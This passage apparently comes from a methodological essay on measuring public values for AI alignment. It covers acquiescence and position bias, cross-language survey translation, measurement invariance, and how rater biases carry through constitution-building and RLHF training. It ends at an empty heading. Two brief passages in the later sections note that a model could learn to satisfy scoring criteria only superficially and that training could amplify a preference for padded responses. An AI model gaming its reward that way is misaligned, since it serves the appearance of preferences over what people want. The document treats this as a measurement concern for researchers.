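Statements that are logical opposites may differ in tone. If we treated the 16-point gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in Donald Rugg's experiment as acquiescence, we would get *a* = −0.16, which is impossible. The harshness of "forbid" must have outweighed any tendency to say yes. Researchers can reduce misreading by writing opposites without "not", but they have to check that the new verb has a similar tone.

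### Forced choice and item-specific options

A forced-choice question asks people which of two opposing positions comes closer to their view. Neither option means "yes", so a person who tends to agree has no obvious default answer.

The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, uses a two-step version that asks which of two opposing claims is more likely to be true and then how confident the person is. Hill and Roberts expected this to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats, although acquiescence could still affect the confidence question. They also tested a multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it worked better than correcting for acquiescence afterward.

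Forced choice suits issues with two clear sides. It works less well on a platform where participants write their own statements, because someone would have to write a fair alternative to each one. It can also make people choose between positions they would rather combine, such as protecting free speech and preventing harm.

With item-specific questions, people choose among possible answers instead of saying whether they agree with a statement. In place of "The AI should refuse to give medical advice", a researcher could ask how often it should refuse, with options from "never" to "always". This leaves no "agree" option to choose by default and removes some ambiguity. A person who disagrees with "The AI should sometimes refuse" might want it to refuse always or never, and an agree-disagree vote would count both views as the same. Developers can also learn from the responses how strict a rule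 people want. However, each question needs its own set of options, so results across 275 statements are harder to compare than percentages of agreement would be.

Having participants rate criteria from −10 to 10, as OpenAI did, only partly solves the problem, because a positive rating still means agreeing with the criterion as written, and some people may prefer positive numbers. OpenAI could check this by reversing some of the criteria for half the participants.

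### Ranking responses

Ranking prevents acquiescence because a person who ranks four responses or statements has to put one last. Revel and Pénigaud describe an example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements meant to express a group's common ground and has people rank four drafts. But a ranking doesn't show whether people would accept any of the options, which a developer needs to know before adopting a rule.

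Ranking is open to other biases, and some people may favor whichever response appears first. If a share *b* of people always do so and the researcher randomizes the order of two responses, a response with real support *p* receives *b*/2 + (1 − *b*)*p* of the choices. With *b* = 0.1, real support of 70% appears as 68%. With random order, position bias makes preferences look weaker but does not change which response wins.

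Randomizing the order doesn't help if people favor longer responses because they look more thorough. If a share *b* of people always choose the longer of two responses, and a share *p* of the rest prefer it for its content, the longer response's observed support is *b* + (1 − *b*)*p*, the same formula as for acquiescence. With *b* = 0.1, a longer response that 45% of people prefer for its content would win with 50.5%. Researchers could measure this bias by comparing a response with a padded version that adds no substance. If the padded version won 55% of the time and everyone without the bias split evenly, *b* would be 0.10.

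## Translation and comparison across cultures

An international project needs each question to mean the same thing in every language, and people in every country to use the answer options in roughly the same way. If either condition fails, people in two countries can hold the same values but give different answers, and a developer may mistake this for a cultural difference in values.

### Three ways a comparison can fail

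The simplest failure is a wrong translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of tests for language models. In one French item, the English word "Wrong" had become "Faux", which means "false", so a moral judgment turned into a factual one. The item was solvable in English but not in French. The same error would be harder to notice in an opinion survey, because there are no correct answers and an odd result could be mistaken for a national trait.

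Respondents in different countries can also understand an accurately translated question differently. The World Values Survey asks whether "most people can be trusted". In 2011, Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared the answers in 51 countries with answers to separate questions about trust in people one knows and trust in strangers. In most countries, respondents took "most people" to mean mainly strangers, but in China and some of its neighbors they had a narrower circle of more familiar people in mind. China's high level of general trust therefore partly reflected trust in familiar people.

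People may understand a question in the same way but use its scale differently. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China claimed more say over their government than people in Mexico, where voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for seven decades. The researchers had also asked respondents to rate fictional people on the same scale. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below the fictional person with the least influence. Chinese respondents apparently counted less influence as "some say" than Mexican respondents did. Countries also differ in how readily people agree with survey statements, which can distort comparisons in a similar way.

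A better translator would have corrected "Faux", but the question about most people needs new wording in every language, and the question about having a say in politics needs information on how people use the scale.

### Translating a questionnaire

Many survey researchers recommend a team method called TRAPD, which Janet Harkness developed and the European Social Survey uses. The letters stand for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Suppose a team has to put "The AI should treat people fairly" into German:

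- **Translation.** Two translators work separately. One chooses "gerecht", which is close to "justly", and the other chooses "fair", a word borrowed from English that suggests playing by the rules.
- **Review.** The translators compare their versions with someone who knows questionnaire design and the purpose of the question.
- **Adjudication.** A person with the authority to decide settles on one version.
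- **Pretesting.** The team tries the question on ordinary German speakers, some of whom might take "gerecht" to mean that everyone should get an equal share.
- **Documentation.** The team records the alternatives and its reasons, so that a researcher who later finds an odd German result can look up what people were asked.

An older check, back-translation, has a second translator put a translation back into English so that the team can compare it with the original. This misses some errors. If "Wrong" in the moral sense is translated as "Faux", which describes a wrong answer, a back-translator could reasonably turn it back into "Wrong", and the two English texts would match. Skilled back-translators may also repair a clumsy phrase without noticing. The method raises false alarms too. "Il pleut des cordes" is a good French version of "It's raining cats and dogs", but it comes back literally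 as "It's raining ropes". Because back-translation only compares two English texts, it can't show how French readers understand the translation.

Studies of AI models often start from machine translation. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used Google Translate to translate 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey into German and Czech. Native speakers then corrected the results, using the survey's official translations as a reference. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, chose human translators for questions from Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories, because the public files contain the wording only in English. They assigned some questions to several translators and had a senior bilingual reviewer settle disagreements the translators couldn't resolve. This process includes much of the team method and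 cost $125 in translators' pay, though the researchers don't describe testing the translations on ordinary respondents.

Thellmann and colleagues studied translation errors in tests that have right answers. The errors were associated with a drop of 6 to 8 percentage points in accuracy, after adjusting for flaws in the English originals. They mostly shifted the scores and left the ranking of models largely unchanged. Values questions have no right answers, so accuracy can't be measured, and the comparable effect on opinions is unknown.

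Using another model to check the translation is only a partial safeguard. Professional linguists marked the errors in 225 of the translated items, and GPT-5.2, the best of the automatic checkers, found 44% of the passages they had marked. Some of the misses reflect disagreement about what counts as an error and where it begins, and only one linguist worked on each language.

Team translation is too slow for a platform where participants vote on each other's statements as soon as they are submitted. Organizers could use machine translation during the vote, then have a team retranslate the statements that scored near the cutoff and have a new sample vote on them.

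### What measurement invariance requires

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way across groups. Researchers usually test for it with several questions about one value. They assume that each answer depends on how strongly people hold the value:

average answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value

The loading is how many points the answer rises when the value grows stronger by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected from people whose value has a strength of zero, so it reflects how readily people give high ratings for reasons other than the value.

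Suppose a survey asks, on a scale from 0 to 10, how cautious a chatbot should be with medical, legal and financial questions. People in countries A and B value caution equally, with a strength of 4, and every loading is 1.

| Question | Intercept in A | Average answer in A | Intercept in B | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Legal | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Financial | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
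| All three | | 5 | | 6 |

Country B looks a full point more cautious, although its people hold the same value. The whole gap comes from the financial question, perhaps because the usual term for financial advice in B's language also suggests get-rich-quick schemes.

Measurement invariance means that a survey measures the same thing in each country. Researchers test for it at three levels, each stricter than the last. The first, configural invariance, means that the same questions belong together in both countries. If three questions were meant to measure one value, but the financial question went with trust in banks in one country, the average of the three would not describe a single value there, so comparing scores would make little sense. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023), a review of psychological studies, found that researchers rarely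 run these tests and that the measures often fail them. In nearly half of the comparisons that failed at the configural level, the groups differed in the number of underlying dimensions.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether older people want more caution than younger people by the same amount in both countries. If the loadings were 1 in A and 0.5 in B, a true difference of 2 units between the age groups in each country would appear as 2 points in A but 1 point in B.

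Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare national averages. The example in the table passes the configural and metric tests but fails the scalar one. A researcher could compare age gaps in the two countries but should not conclude that country B is more cautious.

These tests can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. If people in country B added one point to all three answers, the model would estimate that they held the value more strongly. A scale can therefore pass the scalar test even though one country rates everything higher. The tests also need several questions about the same value, so a project that collects one vote on each statement often can't use them.

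### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Political scientists have used the World Values Survey to place countries on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that either dimension exists as a consistent orientation among the public. Christian Welzel's newer measures of secular and "emancipative" values did better but were still imperfect. Alemán and Woods concluded that these orientations were not very comparable except among a few advanced post-industrial democracies.

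Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that critics were applying the wrong standard, because a measure's validity depends on its links to things outside the survey rather than on the internal coherence of its questions. They argued that emancipative values could lack this coherence among individuals and still be strongly linked to other features of a country. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that the search for internal coherence leads scholars to reject measures that relate to other variables as expected.

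Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argued in *Non-Invariance* (2021) that failed invariance tests come largely from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If half of a country says yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. If 95% of another country says yes to the first and 80% to the second, the correlation cannot exceed 0.46, because at least 15% must say yes to the first and no to the second. The loadings would then differ between the two countries even if everyone understood the questions in the same way.

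Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that statistical models for ordered categories already deal with this problem. Such a model treats a yes as meaning that a person's underlying attitude has passed some threshold, which can be higher for one question than for the other. In the example, the model could estimate a perfect relationship between the underlying attitudes, despite the correlation of 0.46.

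Meuleman and colleagues also rejected the idea that a value is like a price index, which is defined by its components whether or not they rise together. They said Welzel's group had not given enough theoretical reason to treat values this way. Their most damaging objection is that the links to outside variables count as evidence only if the scores are comparable. If people in richer countries read a question more literally and therefore scored higher, the scores would correlate with wealth, and probably with democracy, even if the underlying values were identical everywhere.

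Welzel's group restated its position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), and the argument has since spread to psychology. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) holds that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparative research. A commentary on it, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but doubts that correlations with outside indices can establish whether scores are comparable. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries.

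Welzel's group is right that a failed test does not prove that people misunderstood the questions, at least when the test ignores the ends of the scale. Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument about correlations with outside measures, which can't replace a direct check of the questions. Even if Welzel's defense is right, it covers only indexes that combine many questions, where errors in single items may cancel out. Tests of language models usually compare answers question by question, so these errors remain.

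### Survey answers as the standard for testing models

GlobalOpinionQA and later tests like it treat people's survey answers as "ground truth", the standard for scoring a model. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what Germans will say when an interviewer reads them the German question. It is riskier to conclude that a model's values are closer to Americans' than to Egyptians', because that assumes the questions measure the same thing in both countries.

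The language of the prompt affects the scores. Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring their model closer to speakers of those languages. But Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that switching from English to the language of the local questionnaire improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across eight models and ten countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score for China rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person raised it almost as much, to 0.836.

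The two studies also used different models and obtained the answers differently. Durmus and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigned to each option, while Liu and colleagues asked the models to state what percentage of people would choose each one. Liu and colleagues also took the questions from the survey's own translations, so the models received the same Chinese wording that respondents in China had answered. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the matching wording rather than from any Chinese outlook that the language brings out.

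Other studies find that the effect of prompt language varies. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* that prompts in a country's own language generally made models more accurate, though this depended on the model. Shankar and colleagues found that local languages reduced the mismatch on religious questions but did not remove it. Their translations, though careful, differed from the wording Pew's interviewers had used, which could explain some of the remaining mismatch.

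How a researcher obtains and scores the answers can matter more than the language. Libovický scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between model and population. The square root of this average gives the typical distance. For one Mistral model and the US public, it was about 15% of the scale when the model reasoned first and chose its words partly at random, and 43% when the model always chose the most probable next word. This difference of about 28 percentage points is larger than the 26% distance between Germany and Iran, the two national populations furthest apart in the study. The four models tested were small, and current ones may be steadier.

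Libovický also compared ways of scoring. Two common measures, one based on averages and one on the whole distribution of answers, had a correlation of 0.83 for the Mistral model but only 0.28 for Llama 3. A third measure checked whether answers went together as they do among people, for example whether those who want a stronger role for religion also hold certain views on mothers' employment. On this measure, the Mistral setup with the best match on averages was further from the American pattern (1.62) than any two national populations were from each other (0.95 at most).

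Many tests find that models match rich Western countries best. Liu and colleagues scored the model DeepSeek-R1 at 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Jian and colleagues compared 59 countries and found greater accuracy for the wealthier ones. Training text is a likely cause, but the World Values Survey may contribute. Alemán and Woods found that the value orientations it measures are comparable mainly among rich democracies, and its questions may also fit other countries less well. Nobody appears to have separated the two explanations. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) warn in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that the survey's published results may also be in a model's training data. The model might then repeat those results without giving similar answers on other topics.

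Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey and found that ten commercial models, prompted only in English, agreed more with richer and more educated Europeans. To score each question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. Suppose the model answers 6 on a ten-point scale, and two people who feel equally strongly answer 7 and 10 because one of them avoids the ends of scales. Their scores would be 0.9 and 0.6. If education affects how people use scales, some of the reported gap could come from differences in answering style. It would be hard to explain the whole gap this way, because a habit of choosing high numbers brings people closer to the model on some questions and further away on others.

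Rank correlation reduces the error from differences in how people use rating scales, because the order of topics stays roughly the same if a country's respondents rate everything somewhat higher. A badly translated question would still shift its topic's place in the order. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, ranked topics by the share of each population that favored them and compared this order with the order in a model's responses. They found no consistent link between a model's skill in a language and how well it matched the values of the people who speak it.

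The survey data also contain some of the better evidence of a cultural difference. Portugal and Brazil share a language but show distinct patterns of values, which translation can't easily explain. A change in a model's answers between English and Portuguese is much weaker evidence, because the people whose values are in question have not changed.

### Interviews in 70 languages

Claude conducted Anthropic's interviews with Claude users and rated the attitude toward AI in each transcript from 1 to 7, so participants had no fixed answer scale to interpret. Ratings of 5 or more counted as positive. The regional figures imply that about 76% of participants in Sub-Saharan Africa were positive, compared with 64% in Western Europe. Anthropic suggests several reasons for the difference, including less worry about jobs in poorer regions.

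Claude's coding is another possible reason, since ratings on the 7-point scale now depend on how Claude reads each language. Suppose that 65% of people are positive in each of two countries. Claude recognizes 95% of the transcripts that are not positive in one country's language and 70% in the other's, and it rates the rest as positive. The published figures would be 67% and 76%, and that 9-point difference is most of the gap between Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa. These accuracy figures are invented, as Anthropic's main article gives none by language. Claude also conducts the interviews, so the same weakness could affect both steps. If it mistakes a polite hint of doubt for approval, it will not ask about the doubt during the interview or record a concern afterward.

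Anthropic could test whether translation explains differences between regions by comparing interviews in the same language, such as English interviews from Nigeria and the United States or Spanish interviews from Mexico and Spain. Much of the difference between Africa and the West could remain, because many African participants probably answered in English or French. A gap within one language would suggest differences in the participants' circumstances or in who volunteered, though Claude might still interpret Nigerian English less accurately than American English.

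East Asians were found to worry less about governance (12%, against 15% worldwide) and more about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%, against 16%). This finding is easier to doubt, because the gaps are small and translating abstract ideas such as governance leaves room for judgment. To check Claude's coding, bilingual people could code 200 transcripts in each major language without seeing Claude's codes. If they agreed with Claude 90% of the time, the standard error of that figure would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a language in which agreement was only 80%.

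### English prompts and local explanations

OpenAI's study of its Model Spec avoided translation errors in the prompts by showing all participants the same English text, but some of them were reading in a second language.

Using a foreign language can affect moral judgments. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a bridge to save five others. About 20% said yes in their native language and 33% in a foreign one. One explanation is that a foreign language stirs weaker emotions. Nobody appears to have tested for this effect in rankings of chatbot responses, but it could affect how people rank responses to prompts about topics such as erotic content or discrimination. If Americans and Mexicans ranked the responses differently, the cause might be culture or the weaker emotional effect of a second language.

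Participants could write explanations in their native language, which help show what they meant if the English translation keeps the distinctions they made. A Spanish speaker who wants a chatbot to be "responsable" may mean that it should behave responsibly or that someone should answer for its mistakes. OpenAI could measure the effect of the prompts' language by giving a random half of its bilingual participants translated prompts. If the two halves gave the same rankings, differences between countries would be easier to attribute to people's values.

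### Designing questions for several languages

Drafting in several languages at once can prevent translation problems. Teams usually write a question in English, and translators have to follow its wording. If Spanish and English speakers draft together, they will notice that "The AI should be accountable" has no simple Spanish equivalent, and can change both versions to say that a person or company should answer for the harm an AI causes. But questions acceptable in every language may become bland and leave out ideas that matter a great deal in one place. A survey can keep some of these ideas by adding a few local questions to the shared ones.

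Interviewing people in each language about how they understood the questions can reveal problems that remain even after a joint draft. In a 2014 study of six countries, Dorothée Behr and colleagues used a cheaper, written version of this method. They asked people in a web survey what they associated with "civil disobedience", a term from an international questionnaire. Some thought of peaceful protest and others of violence, and the proportions varied by country. A similar follow-up question to "The AI should respect privacy" could show whether people are thinking of companies, the government or their relatives.

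Anchoring vignettes, such as the descriptions of fictional people in King and colleagues' study, address differences in how people use a scale. Suppose people in country A want a chatbot's caution to be 7 out of 10, and people in country B want 9. Both groups also rate the caution of the same fictional chatbot, which answers a question about mixing two medicines and tells the user to check with a pharmacist. If A rates it 5 and B rates it 7, both want a chatbot somewhat more cautious than the one described, and the difference between their original answers may come from how they use the scale.

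Anchoring vignettes rest on two assumptions: that each person uses the scale the same way to rate the vignette and their own preference, and that everyone understands the vignette the same way. The second assumption could fail for a vignette involving a pharmacist if pharmacists routinely give medical advice in one country but rarely do in the other. Vignettes also lengthen the survey, though researchers can give them to only a random part of the sample in each country.

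To test item functioning, researchers compare how people from different countries who have the same total score on related questions answer a single question. If 70% of those in country A agree with it and only 40% of those in country B do, the question probably works differently in the two countries. Such a test would have flagged the financial question in the earlier example, but not a habit of rating everything one point higher.

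Researchers should find out why an item fails before they drop it. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance in terms of cause and effect, so researchers can learn something about the value being measured from a failure. If the financial question fails because of a misleading word, a new translation will solve the problem. If it fails because many people in country B have lost their savings to fraud, their wish for more caution is real, and a developer would want to know about it.

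## From answers to model behaviour

After collecting people's answers, developers have to turn thousands of votes, rankings and comments into something a model can learn from. This processing can reduce, preserve or magnify errors in the answers, and the people and programs that do it can add new ones.

### From 275 statements to 75 principles

In Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues worked down the 275 statements in order of group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched that number because they had not changed the training method and thought it more likely to succeed with a text of similar length and density. The size of Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how much support a public statement needed, which was a consensus score of 0.723.

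Three people then merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several participants had submitted it. Repetition matters because the training method picks a principle at random for each comparison of responses, so a repeated idea is used more often. Anthropic's constitution does not avoid repetition in this way, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

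If each of the 75 final principles is equally likely to be selected, one with a score of 0.96 influences training as much as one with 0.73, while a statement with 0.72 has no influence. Survey errors therefore matter mainly near the cutoff. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and selecting each in proportion to its score. Overstating a score of 0.70 by 0.05 would then increase the statement's influence by only 7%, whereas with the cutoff it would add a whole principle. However, the constitution would also contain statements that most people rejected.

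Merging can also hide disagreement. One merged principle is to give information in the "most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that 49% of PRISM participants asked for truthfulness in their instructions for an ideal chatbot, far more than asked for any other value. Some of them wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. They could all vote for the merged principle, leaving the model that grades responses during training to choose between their meanings.

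Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selection, merging and the final rewriting as "Choose the response that…" left room for their own judgment. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

People's votes on single statements may not show how they would judge the whole list. *Beyond Preferences* compared two constitutions of ten principles each. People who rated the principles one at a time liked both sets about equally. Of 51 other people who saw the complete constitutions side by side, 41 preferred the same one for their own use. A developer could therefore measure support for every principle accurately and still adopt the constitution that people like less.

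### How the trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described desirable behavior instead of prohibiting bad behavior.

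The models performed almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also had people chat with two models at once and choose the better response, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which rate competitors by their results in head-to-head contests.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
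| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The gap in harmlessness was only just statistically significant. By the usual Elo formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including age, religion and disability. Huang and colleagues link the comparatively large improvement on disability to the principle on accessibility. This is plausible, but they did not train a model without that principle to check.

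However, the public's model matched US public opinion less well. On the OpinionQA survey questions, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe it scored lower because it refused to answer more often, usually with the stated reason of avoiding subjective opinions. The public had asked for an impartial AI, and survey respondents rarely refuse to give an opinion.

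A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a developer ignored the public. Suppose everyone in a country has an opinion on abortion but wants chatbots to stay out of the debate. A model that did what they wanted would never match their answers. The test measures whether a model shares people's opinions, while the project asked people how a model should behave.

Other responses fit the constitutions too. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues wrote many of their prompts to bring out differences, so these examples show that the constitutions could affect behavior but don't show how often they did. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

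These results don't show whether survey errors affected the model. Testing that would require training another model on a second public constitution, written by people who had failed the familiarity screen or voted on different wordings. Nobody appears to have done this.

*Beyond Preferences* comes closest, because its two constitutions were based on different kinds of answers. One came entirely from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two responses. The other took half its principles from the reasons people gave for those comparisons and half from PRISM participants' descriptions of an ideal AI. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Safety came up in 10.7% of the descriptions and 2.5% of the reasons. People who compare responses from a model that is already fairly safe have little reason to mention safety.

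The researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions scored almost the same on general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and on BBQ. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the model whose constitution was based only on comparisons made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of responses, compared with 11% for the other. The method for extracting principles also differed, so the type of answer may not explain the whole gap. Even so, two constitutions can produce similar benchmark scores and very different behavior, so similar scores do not show that an error in a constitution was harmless.

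### OpenAI's reading of its own rules

OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the responses in its study according to the Model Spec, and reports that participants agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content, and around criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

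The 80% agreement rate depends on how one model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI notes that many of the Spec's sentences allow several interpretations and that a different model could produce different rankings. The ranking model had also been trained earlier on human preference data. If the people who supplied that data and the study's participants both liked confident-sounding responses, this shared taste would raise the agreement rate even where the Spec gives no reason to prefer confidence.

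OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model proposed new wording, and the researchers kept proposals that brought the ranking model closer to participants. In the other version, a researcher read participants' rankings and reasons and wrote the proposals, and a model then judged whether the reasons supported them. The researcher noticed participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, which the automated version missed. But a person cannot read all the rankings and reasons in a much larger study.

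OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Someone who ranks a permissive response to a request for erotica above three other responses to the same prompt might still oppose a general rule permitting erotica after thinking about children who use the chatbot. OpenAI says the study did not ask people to weigh that tradeoff. It could have shown each proposed rule to 400 of the original participants, with examples of responses the rule would change. The standard error of each approval rate would have been at most 2.5 percentage points.

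### How CoVal shortens a list of criteria

The shorter version of CoVal has up to four criteria per prompt. To produce it, Hitzig and colleagues used language models, with human review, to rewrite every criterion in a positive form and merge those that repeated an idea. They then selected the highest rated criteria. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

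One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. Participants' criteria included keeping strictly to the economic advantages, adding relevant Islamic context, and discussing the effects on women. Only the last was selected for the short version. Someone who wanted the religious context therefore has no influence on a score based on that version, whereas averaging would only have reduced their influence.

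Scores based on the criteria still predicted a little over 60% of participants' choices in the follow-up study. The figure was similar for both versions of CoVal, and for new participants and those who had written the criteria. The new participants were also volunteers, so the similar figure does not rule out a bias that volunteers share.

Both versions did better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. Averaging should have this effect, because if 65% of people prefer response A to response B, a score that favors A matches 65% of individual choices but always matches the majority. On the original responses, however, the scores matched the crowd's order for only about 60% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two results because the sets of responses differed. The follow-up study also included a response rewritten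 to meet the criteria, so it partly tested whether people liked such rewrites.

Training a model to maximize these scores could introduce another error. Meeting all the criteria in the full version would often require a very long answer, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially. They recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis and research.

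### Why training removes some errors and keeps others

Random errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many similar comparisons. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, but 10% of raters click at random. A then wins 68% of comparisons. Many RLHF methods turn such percentages into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

score of A − score of B = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

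The random clicks reduce the difference in scores from 0.85 to 0.75, but A still comes out ahead.

When raters share a bias, the model can learn it. Suppose 55% of raters choose a padded response over the same response without padding. Padding is then worth ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 points. Adding more raters with the same habit would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify the bias. Developers usually train the model to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. If *k* is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the original odds of one response over another by e^(difference in scores/*k*). With *k* = 0.1, a bias that moved raters' choices by 5 percentage points would raise the share of responses the model pads from 50% to 88%. A stronger penalty would reduce this effect but also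 limit how much the model learned from people's real preferences.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people labeled tweets on one screen or two. It involved 917 people on Prolific, 3,000 tweets and five versions of the task, four of which used separate screens and varied the order of the questions. With one screen, 51.6% of labels marked a tweet as offensive, compared with between 54.4% and 59.0% with separate screens.

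The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. The table shows agreement on offensive language, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Versions compared | Agreement between people's labels | Agreement between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions with separate screens | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
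| The single screen and a version with separate screens | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

The models agreed more with each other than the labels did, as expected if training averaged out much of the raters' random error. Part of the increase may also be because every model started as the same copy of BERT. The model trained on single-screen labels remained noticeably different from the rest, which suggests that the effect of the layout survived training. It also identified offensive language least accurately (77.2%, compared with 79.2 to 80.2% for the others).

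For hate speech, by contrast, labels from different versions agreed less (0.48 to 0.60), but the trained models agreed fairly well (0.75 to 0.84), and the single-screen model did not stand out. Kern and colleagues also found that models did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from other versions. The layout therefore affected the models, but they did not simply reproduce each version's quirks.

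### Later training experiments

Later research has varied who supplies the labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated a population in which half the people (type A) are less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half (type B) are more likely. If a share *p* of the whole population would call it offensive, the shares are *p* − *β* for type A and *p* + *β* for type B. A pool with nine type A labelers and three type B labelers would give an average of

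[9(*p* − *β*) + 3(*p* + *β*)] ÷ 12 = *p* − *β*/2

With *β* = 0.2, a tweet that 80% of the population considers offensive would be labelled offensive 70% of the time. A model trained on those labels would underestimate how many people object to the tweet but still classify it as offensive. This helps explain the simulation's main result. As *β* increased, models trained on unbalanced pools predicted the share of people offended less accurately, but their yes-or-no classifications were about as accurate as those of models trained on a balanced pool. A developer who checked only the classifications would miss the sampling error.

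The researchers corrected the imbalance by duplicating labels from the underrepresented type, which works like survey weighting. For offensive language, this brought the models' estimates close to those from a balanced pool. For hate speech, duplication helped on tweets that divided people but not overall, probably because few tweets received that label. The method requires knowing each labeler's type, as the researchers did in their simulation. In practice, a developer may know a labeler's age and sex but not how easily the labeler takes offense.

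For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and had each rate five chatbot responses on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained seven language models on different subsets of the ratings using direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

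Models trained on women's ratings produced responses 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings, so the differences did not come from the amount of data. These results are direct evidence that the makeup of a group of raters can affect a language model's behaviour.

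How the researchers handled disagreement had larger effects. Compared with no training, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they kept every rating, 22.9 when they averaged the ratings for each response, and 15.8 when they used the majority's rating. It fell by only 3.9 points when they kept only the responses on which all raters agreed, but this left little data to learn from, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses. The amount of data can't easily explain why averaging worked better than majority voting, since both gave one rating per response. An average can preserve the difference between mild and strong objections, which a majority vote often discards.

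The rating format mattered too. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 when the researchers converted the same ratings to yes or no and dropped the neutral ones.

Ali and colleagues treat a larger reduction in toxicity as a better result, but a larger reduction does not show that a model represents its raters more accurately. Men considered the responses less toxic than women did, so a model that followed men's ratings perfectly should produce responses that others consider more toxic. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did the final scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its errors may not have been random.

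### Language models as coders

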